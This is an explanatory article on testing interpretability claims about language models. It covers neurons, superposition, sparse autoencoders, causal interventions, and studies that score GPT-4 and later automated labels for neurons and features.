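# Testing claims about the inside of language models with text explanations, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions

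## Neurons, features and the claims made about them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and change the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation the model learns. The raw record of that computation is an enormous quantity of numbers, so researchers describe it in words. They may say that one part of a model responds to legal language, or that another stands for Texas. Since 2023, they have also used language models to write such descriptions in bulk.

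A description of a neuron or feature can read well and still be wrong. Researchers therefore treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the model's input, or by changing the neuron or feature directly and watching the output. What a test can show depends on the exact claim being tested. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often gather evidence for a modest claim and then report a stronger one.

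### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

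$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

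An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one token. One example is the residual stream after layer 20 at the word "Houston".

Neurons sit inside the MLP, which computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron, and its value on a given token is a single number.

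The entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons, because there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything in particular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could rotate every vector in the stream, undo the rotation in the weights that take those vectors in, and have a model with identical outputs but different numbers in every entry. Inside the MLP, $\sigma$ treats each entry separately, so it at least makes sense to ask what one neuron stands for.

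### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a pattern of values across many neurons) instead of its own neuron.

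A toy case shows how this works. Take a model with two neurons and three concepts to represent, and let the neurons go negative to keep the arithmetic simple. Three directions of length 1, spread evenly at 120 degrees to one another, will do:

- Texas: $d_1 = (0.87,\ 0.5)$
- French text: $d_2 = (-0.87,\ 0.5)$
- closing brackets: $d_3 = (0,\ -1)$

Someone looking only at the second neuron will struggle to label it accurately, because it rises to 0.5 both on Texas and on French text. The concepts lie along directions that don't align with either neuron, which is not a fault in the model.

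This arrangement makes the concepts interfere with one another. Projecting the activation onto $d_1$ (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results) measures how strongly Texas is present. When only Texas is present at strength 1, the reading for Texas is 1 and the readings for the other two concepts are −0.5, which a ReLU removes. When Texas and French text are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0, 1)$ and the reading for each is 0.5, half the true value. The arrangement therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few of them occur together. Larger models have room for far more concepts. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

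Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions, the practical problem is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from one place in a language model. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

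$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each dictionary direction $d_i$, with its strength $z_i$ on the input at hand, is a feature. The dictionary usually holds several times as many directions as the activation has entries. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

in which the left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term, the sparsity term, penalises the use of many features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

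A sparse autoencoder for the toy model could use the three directions above for both its dictionary and its encoder, with all constants set to zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. An activation with Texas at strength 2 is $h = (1.73,\ 1)$. Its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so after the ReLU $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $2d_1$, which is exactly $h$, and the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The autoencoder thus represents two neuron values that were hard to interpret separately as one active feature.

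The sparsity term is needed for this. The three directions sum to zero, so the strengths $(3, 1, 1)$ also rebuild the activation perfectly, but with three features active instead of one. Both answers have the same reconstruction error, but the sparsity term is 0.5 for the three-feature answer and 0.2 for the one-feature answer.

When Texas and French text appear together, each at strength 2, the activation is $(0, 2)$. The projections are 1, 1 and −2, so $z = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\hat h = (0, 1)$. The SAE finds the right concepts at half their strength, and the loss is $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$. SAEs trained on real models also leave part of the activation unexplained, and this error matters whenever someone edits a feature.

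In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also require every dictionary direction to have length 1. Without this constraint, training could shrink the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions, without making anything sparser. The penalty also pulls strengths below their proper values. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths on each input.

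Nothing in the loss rewards directions that a person can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the loss would be equally satisfied if no direction were readable. The label, a short text description of what a neuron or feature responds to or does, comes afterwards, when a person or a language model looks over the inputs on which the feature is strongest and writes down what they share. (The natural language autoencoders of their title write a fresh piece of English for each activation, with no dictionary of features.)

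### Ablation, patching and steering

Recording when a neuron or feature is active shows what its activity correlates with. To find out what it does, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare a score of the output with and without the change. For a prompt about Houston, the score might be the logit of "Texas" minus the logit of "Florida".

Ablation removes the unit's contribution. For a neuron this means setting its value to zero. For a feature it means subtracting the feature from the activation:

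$$h_{\text{new}} = h - z_i\, d_i$$

Setting a unit's value to zero tests whether the model's output on a given input depends on what that unit contributes. Zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron that is always somewhat active, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the unit's average value.

Activation patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with the corresponding one from a run on another prompt. To patch a whole activation, set $h_{\text{new}} = h^{\text{other}}$. To patch a single feature, Cunningham and colleagues shift the activation by the difference in strength between the two runs:

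$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i)\, d_i$$

It answers the question: does this part of the state carry the difference between the two prompts?

Patching is more exact than ablation because the researcher chooses which prompt to copy activations from. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An activation there holds many facts, including that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of them. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. The direction of copying also matters. Suppose an answer needs both component A and component B. Spoiling A in a good run breaks the answer, which shows that A is necessary. Restoring A in a spoiled run does not fix the answer,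 because B is still wrong, so a researcher who tried only that would miss A.

Steering adds a chosen direction. With $\hat v$ a direction of length 1 and $m$ a number that sets the strength of the push,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + m\,\hat v$$

It shows how the output changes when the activation has more of this direction than the model produced, or less of it when $m$ is negative. The direction may be an SAE feature, or it may come from another source, such as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts.

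All the feature formulas here edit $h$ directly, changing only the feature's contribution to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that editing the strengths and feeding the decoder's output back into the model would also delete whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy case with Texas and French text, this would turn $(0, 2)$ into $(0, 1)$ before the researcher had edited anything, and any change in the output would mix the effects of the edit and the deletion.

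### Why an intervention needs a control

Suppose that steering along the "Texas" direction raises the score for "Texas" by 3. To judge whether this supports the label, the researcher needs to know how much an equally large push in a direction unrelated to Texas changes the score, because a strong enough push in any direction disturbs the later layers and affects the score.

The usual control is to steer with a random vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes drawing a vector of random numbers, rescaling it to the length of the steering vector, and applying it to the same prompts. If the random vectors raise the score by 0.1 on average, the steering vector's direction matters, but an average increase of 2.5 would leave little support for its label.

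One random vector is not enough as a control, because even a single random direction can shift behaviour, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions. Models also differ in how easily random vectors change their behaviour, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends comparing an effect with that background sensitivity rather than with zero.

Using a control direction of equal length rules out only one rival explanation, that the effect comes from the size of the push. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sets out two stricter controls. In one, the researcher shuffles the labels on the examples used to compute the direction and then recomputes it, which keeps the data and procedure the same and removes only the meaning. In the other, the control direction must disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. For ablation, the equivalent control is to remove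 the same number of random units. Another useful check is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. If removing the "Texas" unit also ruins the model's arithmetic, "Texas" is a poor description of what the unit does.

### Four claims about a unit labelled "Texas"

Imagine a feature in some model's SAE that carries the label "Texas". Someone who repeats the label may mean any of four things:

1. Information: the activation contains the information that the text concerns Texas.
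2. Activity: the unit is active on text about Texas.
3. Effect: changing the unit changes the output in a specified way, for example by making "Texas" a more likely answer.
4. Use: the model uses the unit to produce its answers about Texas in ordinary operation.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next.

Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a property of the text from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activation contains the information in some form, but the model may not have worked out the property itself. For example, the activation at the word "Houston" surely identifies Houston, and a probe trained on enough city names may learn which state each city is in. The probe's success also doesn't show that the unit labelled "Texas" carries the information, which could be spread across many features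 with other labels.

To say that a unit is active on text about Texas is to make a claim about that particular unit. The test is whether the label "Texas" predicts when the unit is active on text that the labeller never saw. That text should include near misses, such as passages about Oklahoma, cattle ranching or a man named Austin, because the unit's strongest examples might fit the label "oil country" equally well. Šekrst and Geld point out that even a label that predicts well may describe something that tends to accompany what the unit tracks, rather than what it actually tracks. Such a label may fail when the kind of text changes.

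A unit can pass every such test and still have no effect on the model's output, because later layers may ignore its direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) treats what information is present in a model and what information the model uses as separate questions. A probe can read information from states that have no influence on the output, and it can read little from states that do have influence. Only an intervention can support a claim that a unit affects the output, and the claim should specify the edit, its strength, the prompts and the change in output. For example, "Steering at strength 10 makes the model mention Texas on these 200 prompts" is a fair statement of a result, but it doesn't cover the strengths the unit reaches without steering.

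Joshi and colleagues explain this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung is associations, the middle rung is the effects of interventions, and the top rung is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Conclusions on a higher rung cannot be drawn from data on a lower one. Probes and label tests both measure associations. An average effect of an intervention over many prompts is on the middle rung, so it does not by itself show why the model gave one particular answer.

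Most readers take a unit's label to mean that the model uses the unit in the way the label describes, which is the hardest claim to support. For example, a model might complete "Houston is in the state of" with "Texas", and steering the unit might make "Texas" more likely on other prompts. The model may still have answered the Houston prompt through a direct association between the two names, without using the unit. Steering would then have produced the answer through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence.

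That evidence has to come from the model's ordinary states. The unit should be active on the Houston prompt before the answer appears. Removing its natural activation should make "Texas" less likely, and patching in the relevant features from a prompt about Miami should move the answer towards "Florida". Researchers should also trace which later steps depend on the unit and test the other routes by which the model could have reached the answer. The tracing could start from an attribution graph, which maps estimated influences among features on one prompt.

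If ablating a unit has little effect, the model may still use that unit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little in normal operation but take over when the usual component is removed. With a backup, removing the "Texas" unit may barely change the answer even though the model normally relies on it.

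## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, which is far too many for people to inspect one at a time. The team published each label with a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activity. Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford tested some of the best-scoring labels more strictly, and most of them did badly.

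### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, re-ran the procedure and describe it in detail. For one neuron it goes like this:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, each 64 tokens long, through the model and record the neuron's value at every token.
2. Pick the five excerpts in which the neuron reaches its highest values. Show them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its value rescaled to between 0 and 10, and ask it to label what the neuron responds to.
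3. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, without the neuron's values, and have it predict the value at each token. This step is the simulation.
4. Compute the correlation between the simulated values and the real ones. This is the label's score.

A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and a score near 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulation whose values are all half the real ones still scores 1.

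The choice of new excerpts in step 3 matters because most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which uses five random excerpts and five new ones from among those that activate the neuron most strongly.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, based on intervention. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, give the formula:

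$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\ m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\ m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The researcher replaces the neuron's values with the simulated ones, $s(x)$, in the numerator and with the neuron's average, $\mu$, in the denominator. A score of 1 means the simulated values leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means the simulation does no better than the average. This score took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

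### The scores and the stated limits

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total, and describes most of these as not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the top 1,000 neurons, with scores from 0.83 to 0.98, lie mostly in the first few layers. Scores fell with depth, and Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores also fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, although it was meant to scale.

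Much of the difficulty seems to lie with the neurons rather than with GPT-4 or the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler prompts. For GPT-3.5, a weaker explainer, the best of them raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. For GPT-4, none of the four made a significant difference, and the average stayed at about 0.12. These figures use GPT-3.5 as the simulator, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Cunningham and colleagues report that GPT-4's labels came very close to the average quality of labels that humans wrote from similar data.

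OpenAI acknowledged that a short label cannot describe a neuron that responds to many distinct things, or to something for which people have no word. It also noted that the labels describe the text that activates a neuron, but not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. And because a label describes a correlation, even one with a high score could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

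### Is the neuron active on all and only the right inputs?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the high-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first turned each label into a claim that could be false. In what they call the observational mode, a label $E$ picks out a set of strings, and the claim is that the neuron's value is above zero on an input if and only if the input is in that set. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" picks out "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with phrases such as "the year before 2002".

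The researchers counted about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, with labels that scored at least 0.8. They randomly chose 300 of these neurons and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether it fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and dropped the wrong and ambiguous ones.

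The neurons in this top group were active on only 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (the precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the labels (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels do carry information about the neurons.

Within the group, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. Every label in the sample had an OpenAI score between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect, so the result is limited evidence against OpenAI's score. It does mean that a label scored 0.95 deserves no more trust than one scored 0.82. The test is also strict because it counts any value above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one.

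One neuron has the label "days of the week". As the label predicts, it is active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening. But it is inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery", and it is consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". Huang and colleagues found that the days that failed to activate the neuron had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern, and days of the week are among the most common things to follow "on" in ordinary text. This pattern doesn't explain the activation on "Wednesday" in the first example, where the preceding word is "every".

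Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as whether the pandemic had a "negligible" or "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron was about as active on the big changes as on the small ones. Among 100 labels that missed some of their neuron's activity, at least six left out activity on the opposite of what they described. In most of the others, the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as one would expect if neurons are polysemantic.

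### Swapping a neuron's value between inputs

In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues read the label as the stronger claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects the model's answer through this neuron.

Their test is activation patching applied to neurons. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is", save the neuron's value, and put that value into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In symbols, with $b$ the base prompt (2023), $s$ the source prompt (2000), $z$ the neuron's value on $s$, and $\tau$ a function that reads off the model's answer, the claim is that

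$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

for every pair of prompts in the task. The researchers scored each intervention by the percentage of pairs for which this holds.

The researchers expected a single neuron to have little effect, so they tested groups. They sorted labels into a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons. For each concept they devised two tasks that GPT-2 XL solves, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres, and made 256 pairs of prompts per task. They ranked the neurons by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, at random, and, without labels, by how selectively they were active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts. For each ranking, they swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100% of neurons between the prompts in each pair.

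On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The labels beat chance only for numbers. Choosing neurons by their activity worked much better on every task, including numbers. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activity accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer. Some neurons therefore do matter for these tasks, but choosing by label mostly missed them. The comparison somewhat favours the ranking by activity, because that ranking used the test prompts themselves.

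This result rules out looking up "locations" in the labels to find the neurons to edit, which a reader might easily try. It does not refute anything Bills and colleagues claimed, because OpenAI had never said that its labels described effects. It is also weaker evidence about any particular neuron. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way, but their test requires a complete change of answer, so a neuron that supplies a hundredth of the evidence for a year would fail it.

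### How a label can score well and still be wrong

The score comes from ten excerpts, and Huang and colleagues show with a small example how these can miss a large error in a label. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", since that is what activates the neuron. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. Unless a top excerpt also mentions "2001", the label will almost certainly score 1, because the simulated activations match the real ones. On a text of just four tokens, "2000", "2001", "pizza" and "the", the real activations are (10, 0, 0, 0) and the simulated ones are (10, 10, 0, 0), so the correlation for the same label is only 0.58.

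Simulation scoring has a known bias toward labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it tends to score well because it covers all of the feature's activity. The cases where it wrongly predicts activity, such as "stop" in "bus stop", are too rare in the scoring text to lower the score much.

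Relying on the strongest excerpts also hides what a neuron does at lower values. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which deals with image models, reports that a neuron's influence on the output is spread quite evenly across inputs, so its highest values are a poor summary of what it does. The strongest excerpts can also make two concepts look like one. If a neuron's top examples are all days of the week after "on", GPT-4 cannot tell from them whether the day or the preceding "on" matters.

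Vague wording makes a label harder to test. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether mozzarella counts, so the simulator has to guess. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that a high score may therefore owe more to the simulator's skill at spotting patterns than to the label. A milder version of this objection applies to Huang and colleagues' own error rates, because they used GPT-3.5 to determine which strings a label covers.

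None of this explains the weak results of the swaps, which are more likely due to GPT-2 XL spreading a concept over many neurons. Huang and colleagues trained probes that used the values of several neurons at once to predict whether a string fits a label. The F1 score reached 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels resembled the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 neurons drawn at random from a layer. That random neurons do nearly as well suggests the information is spread across the layer, so even a perfectly accurate label for one neuron would describe only a small part of how the model handles the concept.

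### From neurons to learned features

Bills and colleagues had already looked beyond single neurons. Starting from random directions in layer 10, they alternated between having GPT-4 explain a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. High scores were partly guaranteed because the search optimised the score itself, but it showed that GPT-4 can describe some directions far better than neurons.

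Sparse autoencoders can find directions without using GPT-4. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same explain-and-simulate procedure to sparse autoencoder features from small open models called Pythia. On average, the features scored well above individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Scores also varied widely between features. Among the first five in one layer's dictionary, a feature explained as "the number '5'" and some names scored 0.57, while one explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

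This comparison used the score that Huang and colleagues criticised, so it supports features over the alternatives but does not show that any given label is right. Many researchers moved to features anyway, because a unit that responds to one thing can in principle have a short, accurate label. They later developed other ways of scoring those labels. However, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features accounting for the largest share of the activity are systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

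## Labels for sparse autoencoder features, tested on inputs and on outputs

Sparse autoencoders for open models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 can have more than 100,000 features at a single layer. The explain-and-simulate procedure that OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL is too expensive at that scale. EleutherAI estimates that earlier methods cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features, compared with $1,300 for its own pipeline. That pipeline, like OpenAI's, mainly tests whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Researchers have since focused more on whether a label predicts the feature's effect on the model's output. A label that does well on one test often does badly on the other.

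### Scoring a label on text

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the EleutherAI pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Then they ask Llama 3.1 70B for a short label for each feature, showing it forty excerpts that activate the feature. Each excerpt is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked.

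They treat the label as a rule for separating text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Four of their five scores measure how well another model can apply the rule:

- Detection: the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which ones activate the feature. The label has to describe the right kind of text, but need not identify the exact token.
- Fuzzing: some tokens in each excerpt are highlighted, and the scorer decides whether the highlights are in the right place. The label has to pick out the right tokens.
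- Surprisal: a language model measures how much more probable an excerpt becomes when the label comes before it, compared with the filler label "Various unrelated sentences". The label should help more on activating excerpts than on others.
- Embedding: a small model turns the label and the excerpts into vectors. The label's vector should lie closer to the activating excerpts.

Guessing scores about 0.5 on all four. For a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels that people wrote for 100 features did no better, at 0.75 and 0.74.

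The same label can score high on one test and low on another. The label for one feature in layer 8, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the feature is active on words such as "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection because nearly every sentence contains such a verb, so the scorer could not tell which sentences activated the feature.

The choice of excerpts given to the explainer also matters. Given only the strongest excerpts for another feature, Llama wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. A mixed sample, drawn from the feature's whole activation range, also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a label that covered these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Weaker excerpts can also make a label worse. For one feature, Llama wrote a clear label about food and leftovers from the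 strongest excerpts (0.89), but a vague one about words near prepositions and articles from a mixed sample (0.54). On average, labels from mixed samples score slightly higher.

### A label that is too broad

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the small open model Qwen3-4B. The feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, is English negative contractions with "n't". When Han and colleagues tested the feature on new sentences, it was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

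Some invented numbers show how well such a label can score. Suppose the detection test uses 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't, and that 4 of the random ones contain "don't" or a similar word. A scorer that applies the label perfectly gets all 100 activating excerpts right and 96 of the others:

$$\frac{100 + 96}{200} = 0.98$$

The correct label, "can't", scores 1.00, so the test barely distinguishes the two labels. A label that is too narrow scores much lower. If "I can't" fits only 30 of the activating excerpts, it scores $(30 + 100)/200 = 0.65$.

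The balanced test doesn't show how often the broad label is wrong in ordinary text. If one excerpt in a thousand activates the feature, and 4% of the rest contain another negative contraction, the label will predict activity in about 41 of every thousand excerpts and be right about one of them.

Choosing harder negatives fixes this. If all 100 non-activating excerpts contain "don't", "won't" or "isn't", the broad label scores $(100 + 0)/200 = 0.50$, no better than guessing, while the label "can't" still scores 1.00. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search systematically for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also improved the labels by writing each one as a set of separate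 components, which suits a feature that responds to several things, and by refining it step by step in a branching search.

Close negatives matter most for ambitious labels. A feature may seem to track reasoning because it is more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that such a feature may only track cues that tend to accompany reasoning. They test this by inserting the suspected cue tokens into other text and by having a language model look for counterexamples.

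A label may pass these tests even if its feature is not one of the model's own building blocks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones in which part of the network stays fixed at random values during training. The partly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. A completely random autoencoder tested by Paulo and colleagues scored only about 0.55, close to guessing. In the partly random autoencoders, the rest of the network still learns, and that is apparently enough to produce features with predictable activity.

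### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features don't activate on any simple pattern in the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, so fully describing the inputs that activate it would require explaining how the model predicts the word. Its detection score was only 0.6.

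Their fifth score, intervention scoring, is for cases like this. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers steer with the feature, and writes a label from those. The model then continues a set of prompts twice, once with steering and once without, and a scorer estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation. With $z$ the label, $i$ the steered text and $g$ the normal text,

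$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. If the label "reputation" has probability 0.04 after the steered text and 0.01 after the normal text, that prompt contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. An irrelevant label contributes about zero.

A strong enough intervention on any feature makes its effect easy to describe, because the model produces the same few words whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore compare only interventions that shift the next-token probabilities by the same amount. In these comparisons, real labels scored higher than both labels shuffled among features and labels for the features of a random autoencoder. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem meaningless when judged by their inputs have a describable effect on the output.

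Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare labels from activating text with two cheaper kinds of label from the output side. VocabProj needs no text at all. It treats the feature's direction $d_i$ as if it were the final residual stream and converts it into logits:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to compute its logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before that step. A language model then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange steers with the feature on 32 random excerpts and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it includes effects that pass through later layers.

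For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge sees the three sets of text and picks the one that fits the label, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

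| Source of the label | Gemma 2, residual stream: input / output | Gemma 2, MLP: input / output | Llama 3.1, residual stream: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activating inputs | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| One label from all three sets of data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
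| All three labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

On Gemma 2, labels based on activating inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs (TokenChange and VocabProj) did better on the output test. On Llama 3.1, labels based on activating inputs passed the output test as often as TokenChange labels and more often than VocabProj labels, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the Gemma 2 pattern as true of every model. Combining the evidence helped more consistently. On Gemma 2's residual stream, a single label based on all three sets of data scored 10 points higher than the best single method on the input test and 8 points higher on the output test.

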